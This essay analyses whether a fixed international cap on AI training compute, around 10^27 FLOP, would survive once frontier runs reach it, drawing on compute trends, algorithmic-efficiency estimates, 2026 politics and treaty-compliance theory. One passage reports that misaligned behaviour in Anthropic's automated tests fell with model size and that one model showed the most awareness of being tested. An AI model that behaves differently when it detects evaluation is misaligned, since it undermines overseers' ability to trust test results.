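# Whether a fixed high compute cap holds once frontier AI training reaches it

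## What is a high compute cap, and how close is frontier training to one?

A compute cap is a rule that forbids any AI training run above a stated amount of computation. In a training run, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. This process consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and researchers measure its size by counting them. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast chips work, and some proposals limit both this speed and training compute.

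Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computation used to train AI models, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

A cap binds when at least one party would train a larger model without it. A headroom cap does not bind at first, because it is set above the largest training run anyone has made when governments agree on it. A government therefore gives up very little in the year it accepts the cap, but it gives up more later, when chips and budgets have grown and some developer wants a run that the cap forbids.

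### The proposed ceilings

Two published proposals put the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, twice the Grok 4 figure. One appears in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argues that computation is a practical thing to limit because the chips that train large models are scarce, expensive and made by a handful of firms, while software crosses borders for free and anyone can modify it. The United States and China would each have to decide against building superintelligence, then agree on a hard, verified limit that other countries would join.

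That limit covers all the computation that goes into a model's output, starting at 10^27 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running finished models. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s very roughly with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the second limit would allow one AI system to run on about 100,000 of them. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

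Aguirre gives little explanation of how the number was chosen. A note says that 10^27 was more compute than had been used to train any system at the time, and that a larger or smaller figure might be justified as people learn how capability scales with compute. Both limits are described as "adjustable as appropriate". Aguirre mostly worries that the cap will need to come down, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. But the wording also allows an increase, which a developer that has reached the cap will want.

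*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) uses the same 10^27 figure and would route all frontier development through a single international body. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and finds that only four name a threshold.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Bans running models faster than | Licensing, reporting or monitoring from | Ban compared with Grok 4 |
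|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 2 times higher |
| Miotti and others | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 2 times higher |
| Al Ramiah and others | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | 50 times lower |
| Scher and others | 10^24 FLOP | no figure | 10^22 FLOP | 500 times lower |

The limits of 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP are a different kind of policy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some models trained with far less compute than the largest already exceed their limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). They chose a low threshold deliberately, reasoning that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that a threshold set too high would do far more harm than one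 set too low. A cap like theirs restricts training from the day it takes effect, so governments would have to accept its full consequences before signing. A headroom cap lets them put that off, which makes it easier to agree to but means it isn't really tested until training reaches it. Scher and colleagues would also let the parties change the thresholds, either during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect.

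### How close the largest runs are

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If the largest run so far used R FLOP, and the largest runs grow by a factor g each year, they reach a cap of C FLOP after

t = ln(C / R) / ln(g) years.

With R at 5 × 10^26, C at 10^27 and g at 5, this gives ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43 years, which is a little over five months. Counting from Grok 4's release, the trend line crosses 10^27 in about mid-December 2025. With fourfold annual growth, the crossing would come less than a month later, and with sixfold growth it would come a couple of weeks earlier.

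If training compute grows fivefold a year, making the cap ten times higher delays the date it begins to bind by only ln 10 / ln 5, or 1.43 years. On that trend, a cap of 10^28 FLOP would begin to bind in about May 2027. If that growth has continued, the largest training run of December 2026 is near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times Aguirre's and Miotti's ceiling.

Actual runs do not follow the line smoothly, and "frontier training" can mean either the largest runs or the ones that most advance capability, which are sometimes different. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and applied it to a smaller model. A compute cap limits only the amount of compute, so a run like this could advance capability while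 staying under the cap. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, attributed the lull in very large runs to a chip shortage and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and expected the lull to be temporary.

A shortage of hardware no longer looks like much of an obstacle. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI in September 2026, which Amazon operates for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a developer used the whole site and got 40% of that theoretical speed, which is roughly typical, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks. Developers also need those chips to serve customers, so this calculation shows only that such a run is physically easy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports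 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though that spending also covers running models as well as training them.

The public estimates of training runs above 10^27 FLOP come from an internet forum. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest pretraining run (the main run, before post-training) used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and attributes it to "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, and possibly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. Epoch's September 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, and none of the work Epoch listed between 4 November and 3 December gives a newer figure, although its staff were by then testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Nesov expects about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, which is growth of a little under four times a year until 2028 and a little over two times a year after that.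 At that slower pace, training would take somewhat longer to reach a cap of 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP than the fivefold annual trend implies.

A comment under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* derives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for one training run. It starts with the power available to each leading company in late 2025, about 1 to 2 gigawatts, and assumes that 300 megawatts went to one run. That is enough for about 200,000 H100 chips or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set can perform about 4 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that trades accuracy for speed. Running for three months at 40% of full speed yields 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The commenter is apparently Nesov again, since other readers reply to "Vladimir", so the two estimates probably come from the same person.

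Every step in that estimate is a guess about something the companies don't disclose. If the run lasted two months, the total drops to about 9 × 10^26, under the cap. If the developer used 16-bit arithmetic, on which these chips are about half as fast, it drops to about 6.5 × 10^26. The comment also gives an estimate based on model size. At 120 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, 10^27 FLOP suits a model that uses 1.2 trillion parameters for each token. But by the comment's own guess, the real models use fewer, perhaps 800 billion, and would need less than half as much compute at the same ratio of data to parameters.

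Epoch's method also has gaps. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch infers training compute from the model's performance, usually its scores on standard tests (Epoch AI, *Models over 1e25 FLOP*). This is less reliable the more a company gains from better data or post-training. Epoch's dataset also covers only models the public knows about, and the public often learns of them some time after they were trained (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

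In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The organisers will accept a developer's own statement or, if there is none, an Epoch estimate, even one that Epoch labels speculative. No model in Epoch's September 2026 figures meets that test. But the growth trend, the available chips and Nesov's estimate together make it more likely than not that some company has already trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, even if nobody outside the companies can demonstrate it.

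A treaty that set the cap at 10^27 FLOP in December 2026 might well constrain frontier training from its first day, so negotiators who wanted headroom would have to start at 10^28 or above. In May 2025, Epoch's researchers identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. They concluded that regulators who rely on compute thresholds would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

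### Compute limits in the politics of late 2026

No compute cap is in force anywhere, at 10^27 FLOP or any other level. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", but developers may train above it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for an agreement like the one they proposed did not yet exist, and the events of September 2026 support that assessment.

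On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. *特朗普拒绝AI巨头放缓呼吁 称保持美国领先地位* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he asked for independent supervision of model development, regulation across the industry and a global agreement on oversight. None of the three is a fixed cap on training compute. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed the call, but other executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, did not share the alarm.

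President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, and CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks significant legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident.

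Beijing objected to the essay for a different reason, which was that Amodei had paired his call for a slowdown with a demand that Washington keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Associated Press, *China rejects Anthropic CEO's call to curb its AI development*, 2026). Neither reply proposes or rules out a limit that treats both countries alike. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping spent that weekend promoting a Chinese-led open-source AI network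 to developing economies, and that Amodei concedes a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach.

By the end of the month the American position had softened a little in form. On 29 September Trump said that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of the technology. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) had no details of the accord that day, but quotes him promising a few hours earlier to "never stifle" the technology's growth. Such reviews leave developers free to train at any scale.

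A headroom cap is still a proposal, and the most commonly proposed number may already be out of date. If governments adopted a cap of 10^27 or higher and the largest training runs then reached it, the parties could raise it so that the next run is legal. They could also abandon it by withdrawing from the agreement or letting it lapse. One of them could secretly train above the limit while claiming to observe it. Or they could keep the cap and go without the larger models.

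## Would the ceiling slow AI progress once the largest runs reach it?

The pressure on a compute cap depends on how much AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than better training methods. A developer at the cap gives up whatever a larger run would have added to its models. If that is a lot, the developer and its government have good reason to get the cap raised or to break it. But if better methods would bring nearly the same improvement without more compute, they lose little by keeping to the cap, and it may well survive.

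### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

E = C × A

C is training compute in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better model design, data and training procedures have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability since a reference date. If the reference date is 2026, and matching a model that took 10^27 FLOP that year takes only 10^26 in 2028, A has risen from 1 to 10.

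A compute cap limits training compute but not algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer reaches a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and efficiency then triples every year. After two years, the developer could stay within the cap and still train a model about as capable as one that would have required 9 × 10^27 FLOP at the start.

Progress still slows under the cap, because without it both training compute and algorithmic efficiency would grow. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and efficiency threefold, then effective compute, which is their product, grows fifteenfold a year without the cap and threefold with it. Scores on capability tests tend to rise by similar steps each time effective compute doubles, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of this growth. Since ln 3 / ln 15 is about 0.41, progress would continue at about 41% of its former pace.

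The same arithmetic gives the value of breaking the cap. If A grows by a factor a each year, permitted runs match today's run of k times the cap after

t = ln k / ln a years.

With A tripling, a run ten times over the cap is worth a lead of about 2.1 years.

### How fast methods are improving

Published estimates of A's growth range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. The lowest is from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI estimates about sixfold, by comparing frontier models' capability scores with their training compute and estimating statistically how much of the gain came from each source. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, also gives estimates that are higher than those in earlier work but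 broadly consistent with them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16× to 60× per year. It fits a trend line to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them. Unlike Ho's figure, this one includes post-training. It is also sensitive to the starting point, because when one developer has used an enormous amount of compute to make up for poor methods, the next to reach the same level looks very efficient by comparison. The figure describes catching up with a level that somebody has already reached. A developer at the cap wants to go beyond every existing model, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide.

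Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, which fall somewhere in the middle of the estimates. The table below applies the two calculations above to each estimate, assuming C grows fivefold a year until it reaches the cap.

| Source of estimate | Yearly growth in A | Pace of progress that remains under the cap | Lead from a run ten times over the cap |
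|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 41% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 6 times | 53% | 15 months |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10 times | 59% | 12 months |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 63% | 10 months |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 72% | 7 months |

*My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress, which fits the lower half of the table. So on any of these estimates, a cap would slow progress noticeably but not stop it.

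All of them come from years when training compute was growing fast, though, and A might grow more slowly once C stops. One reason is that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard model from economics. Writing X for the compute spent on experiments, it assumes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ, with β and λ above zero.

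Here β describes how much harder further improvements become as A rises, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. When A grows at a steady rate, that rate is λ/β times the growth rate of X. If experiment compute stopped growing, improvement in methods would tail off.

A cap on single runs doesn't limit the total compute a developer uses for experiments. A developer could run a hundred experiments of 10^25 FLOP each, which together use as much compute as one run at a 10^27 cap, and then run another hundred. It could also run experiments on the chips it would otherwise have used for a bigger training run. Methods would then improve faster, which would make up for part of the progress lost to the cap. A limit on the total number of chips would leave much less room for this.

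The other reason is that some methods help more at larger scale. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each token. It might save about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a real example, drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows as developers scale up. Under a cap, the gains from methods like these would stop growing with scale.

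How much this matters depends on how companies measure A. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company records a gain of about three. To find the gain at fixed compute, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10^25 FLOP and compare again, which might give 2.5. Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably measure every few months, before compute has grown much. This is a guess about internal practice, but if it is right, most of the growth in A would continue under a cap.

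### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many used far less, according to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability.

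A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses less than a fifth of the compute Epoch estimates for Grok 4, and a tenth of what the 10^27 ceiling allows. If runs of that size grew fivefold a year from now on, they would reach 10^27 in 1.4 years and 10^28 in 2.9 years. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever putting more than 10^26 FLOP into one run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. Kaplan added that compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for that research, because experiments, synthetic data and post-training all use it.

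McCandlish's statement doesn't give the total for each model or identify the exceptions to "most". The exceptions matter most for a cap, since it forbids only the very largest runs. Nesov, the forum writer who estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for "probably Mythos 5", addressed this in a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The models below that level would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

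Anthropic's accounting method is also mostly unknown. backslashN notes a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts the compute used to produce synthetic data or, when it resumes training from an earlier version of a model, the compute used to train that version. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which number format it used. An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one FLOP, though Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast.

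Smaller models can also learn from larger ones, a technique called distillation. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability this way, from the model underlying Mythos 5. If frontier models trained with less compute depend on one trained with much more, their low compute totals are a poor guide to progress under a cap, because the cap would forbid the next high-compute model and leave the smaller ones with nothing better to learn from.

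The disclosure weakens the case that somebody has already exceeded 10^27 FLOP. Nesov's reply uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, well under the earlier estimate for the Mythos class. Given the growth trend and the available chips, some other company may still have passed 10^27, but without Nesov's estimate the odds look closer to even.

### Capability gains without better pretraining

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as equivalent.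 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress in this kind of prediction as central to understanding progress in AI.

Loss does not reflect training done after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, through which models learn to solve science problems and write code. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 took from the charts. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

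| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A developer that had stopped improving its pretraining in 2024 could still have made progress for quite a while.

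Reinforcement learning might not be able to repeat its early gains under a compute cap. When OpenAI trained o1, reinforcement learning at this scale was new and had a lot of room to grow. A cap on training compute covers both reinforcement learning and pretraining, so once a run reaches the limit, more compute for one leaves less for the other. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too large to double again. Neither company has published the split.

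Pretraining has started improving quickly again too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times and reports that the Epoch index shows no comparable acceleration.

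Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens, and that the test set is small by OpenAI's own admission. Mowshowitz still thinks the improvement is real. The chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. The steep fall came after GPT-5.2.

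The steep fall may have come from better pretraining methods, which OpenAI could also have used under a compute cap, or from much larger runs, which a cap could have blocked. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that both contributed. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research, and then used the chips it had built up for a series of larger runs. If that is right, a cap would have blocked some of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from OpenAI's loss figures because they come without compute totals.

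Anthropic's figures suggest a larger role for methods. Its loss was 0.279 in February 2025, and 机器之心 lists 0.250 for Fable 5 in June 2026, 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Opus 5.5 reached a lower loss than Fable 5 even though it is presumably smaller, since the Opus line has smaller models than the Fable line. Nesov takes this as a sign of new methods that multiply effective compute by about three. Even with those methods, matching Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 FLOP by Nesov's figures.

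METR also found that Anthropic's capability scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR suspects that AI's own contribution to research explains much of this, but has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), suggests instead that Anthropic got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. If so, the acceleration may be a one-off. dprkay quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute was not responsible. This rules out faster compute growth as the cause, but compute may have kept growing at its usual rate, and a cap would end that growth.

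Developers can also compensate for smaller training runs by letting a finished model write more while it works on a problem. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note of 5 December in which METR proposes that one reason OpenAI's loss and capability trends differ is that models vary in how well they use additional output, and those that use it well score higher on tests. The additional output uses compute after training, so a cap on training doesn't restrict it. Aguirre's separate limit on running speed would restrict it only at very large scale.

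### An irrelevant cap or a tempting one

One reading of this evidence is that a high cap would last because it would hardly matter. Companies would keep finding ways to build frontier models with less compute, most runs would stay far below the ceiling, and companies that reached it would lose only part of their yearly progress. Few people would want to change the cap, so governments could leave it alone for years. McCandlish's disclosure and Kaplan's forecast both support this reading, as does OpenAI's probable choice to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

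Better methods might instead give a developer more reason to exceed the cap, by making each additional FLOP more productive. Whether they do depends on what the developer values. Suppose it values a capability score K = k × ln(C × A), where C is training compute, A is the efficiency of its methods and k is a constant. A run at m times the cap then adds k × ln m points, regardless of A. A tenfold larger run adds the same number of points before and after methods improve, so by this measure the incentive to exceed the cap doesn't change.

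Customers, however, pay for the work a model can do rather than for points on a capability index, and one common measure of that work is the length of task the model can complete. dprkay notes that a steady rise in the index corresponds to an exponential rise in task length. If task length follows Y = (C × A)^b, with b above zero, then a run m times over the cap adds (m^b − 1) × (C × A)^b, which grows with A. For illustration, if b is 0.5 and A triples every year, the same breach of the cap adds three times as much task length after two years as it did at the start.

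Rivalry between countries depends on another quantity, the lead in time, which shrinks as methods improve faster. A run ten times over the cap gives a lead of about two years if A triples annually and one year if it grows tenfold, though even a year is a long time in a race. If Epoch's sixfold estimate and fivefold growth in compute describe the period since September 2024, a cap would cut the yearly gain on Epoch's index from 14 points to about 7, and a run ten times over the cap would add 9 or 10 points. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model was only 6.9 points ahead of its best public one on the company's own version of the index.

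Developers may want larger runs for reasons besides capability. 机器之心 reports that, among four recent Claude models, misaligned behaviour in automated tests became rarer as the pretrained model got larger, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. If the pattern holds, a developer could ask for a higher cap on safety grounds.

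On balance, the cap looks irrelevant until the largest runs reach it, which may take longer than the fivefold trend implies. After that it would matter, because even with fast-improving methods, a much larger run would still be worth many months of progress. Companies keep planning bigger runs, which they would have little reason to do if they believed otherwise.

The companies could settle most of this with data they probably already have. They could publish the total compute behind each model, including the compute used to generate synthetic data, for any earlier training the model builds on and for any larger model it learned from. They could also train models with this year's methods on last year's compute, as Davidson proposes, to show how fast A grows when C is fixed. The most direct test would be to compare the results of the same methods, including reinforcement learning, at 10^26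 and 10^27 FLOP. If the results differed little, a cap in that range could have no noticeable effect, whereas a large difference would mean that developers at the ceiling have a lot to gain by exceeding it.

Anthropic's next big run may provide some evidence before then. The company has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov puts the new start in January 2027 and guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, but if that guess is right, it still wants a run at least fifteen times larger, which a 10^27 cap would forbid.

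## Why might governments that accepted a distant ceiling turn against it when it binds?

A government that signed a headroom cap may turn against it when it begins to bind, even if its aims haven't changed and it has learned nothing new about AI, because it must give up more to keep the promise than it did to make it.

### Time inconsistency

A government may abandon its best plan even if its aims never change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds houses. But once people have built them, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building there would have avoided the expense.

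In the general version, private decisions made today (x1) depend partly on the policy people expect tomorrow (π2), and tomorrow's private decisions (x2) depend partly on today's. S measures how well things turn out overall. A government choosing π2 in advance should count the effect of that choice on x1:

(∂x1/∂π2) × (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 × ∂x2/∂x1)

By tomorrow, it is too late for any policy to change x1, so a government choosing the best policy then leaves this term out. The two choices are generally the same only if the term is zero.

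Under a compute cap, companies decide today how large a training site to build and how hard to look for methods that need less compute. A company that expects governments to hold the cap has more reason to invest in efficient methods, which make the cap less restrictive. If it expects them to raise the cap, it will prepare for bigger runs and have the chips in place by the time the cap binds. Raising the cap then looks more attractive to governments than if everyone had expected it to hold. The effect is probably weaker than on the flood plain, because developers also need large data centres for experiments and for serving customers, and would build many of them anyway.

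In Kydland and Prescott's model, even a policymaker who considers the entire future has no way to make later policymakers take account of how their choices affect expectations today. A treaty partly solves this problem because a government that leaves it faces consequences. Whether those consequences are enough to deter a government depends on what it would gain by leaving.

### What compliance shows before the cap binds

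Governments keep most of their treaties, but this may be weak evidence that they would keep a compute cap, because they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates why a good compliance record can mislead. In its example, a school board member finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes at concerts than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

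Downs and colleagues therefore compare treaties by depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The American–Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s, known as SALT, were shallow by this standard. The first froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both sides add missiles on submarines, and the second allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Each country could comply while more or less carrying out the programme it had already planned.

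Deeper treaties need heavier punishments, because each party gains more by breaking them. In a model of two countries with 100% tariffs, Downs and colleagues find that threatening two periods of retaliation can enforce a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't enforce a cut of more than about 37%. Oil tankers fit this pattern. From 1954 to 1978, they discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit of oil. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required ships to carry equipment that reduced the pollution and began keeping ships without it in port, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

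A headroom cap requires no sacrifice from governments until it binds, and then requires a larger one each year without anyone amending it. If the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the cap makes them 80% smaller than they would have been after one year, 96% smaller after two and more than 99% smaller after three. These percentages exaggerate the sacrifice, since capability follows the logarithm of compute more closely than compute itself, but the sacrifice still grows. When trade negotiators made trade rules stricter, they also strengthened the punishments for breaking them. A headroom cap gets stricter without a negotiation in which governments could do the same, so punishments that suit the first year may be much too weak for the fourth.

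A government's compliance before the cap binds is almost no guide to whether it will comply afterwards. A government that means to keep the cap for good and one that means to drop it as soon as it binds will both comply fully at first, so their compliance doesn't help us tell them apart. The exception is any duty that is burdensome from the start, such as admitting inspectors or declaring chips. Shirking those duties would be some evidence that a government won't keep the cap once it binds.

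Three treaties from the end of the cold war count against the argument. They eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, reduced conventional forces in Europe and cut long-range nuclear arsenals, with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements of this kind exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look. The cuts are large compared with what the Soviet Union had been building, but the political system behind that buildup was gone.

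### The case for habit

The view that Downs and colleagues were answering comes partly from *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), which assumes that states generally tend to comply with treaties and acknowledges that this can't be proved or disproved. Chayes and Chayes argue that officials don't have time to keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they normally follow the existing rule, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Governments also feel bound by law, and they shape treaties to suit their interests before signing. Chayes and Chayes consider deliberate breaches rare, and think governments usually fall short because of vague wording, weak administration or the time it takes to change an economy.

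Chayes and Chayes accept that a government's incentives may have changed by the time it has to comply, and that deliberate breaches become likelier when circumstances have changed significantly. A cap that begins to bind is clearly such a change, and the companies it stops will press officials to reconsider complying. Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. If inconvenient commitments are that rare, governments can easily achieve a good overall record of compliance, so those forty cases are a better guide to how they would treat a binding cap than the rest of the record.

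The habit of compliance probably affects how a government gets out of a limit more than whether it does. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based missile defences, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted. It tried to reinterpret the treaty because abandoning it would have done more political damage at home. Governments could similarly argue over whether a compute cap should count the compute used to make synthetic data, or whether an 8-bit operation should count the same as a 16-bit one. Chayes and Chayes add that lasting treaties adapt through amendments or new readings of the text. A government can follow the rules and still get its larger run by having the cap raised, so the habit of compliance does more to preserve the treaty than to keep the cap at its original level.

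Even full compliance does not guarantee that a limit achieves anything. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Domestic politics would also shift. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, describes the theory that treaties change what states do by mobilising domestic groups that favour compliance. It then discusses the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin's point that one must also consider those who stand to lose. Hardly anyone stands to lose from a headroom cap until it binds, when the losers come to include some of the most valuable companies in the world.

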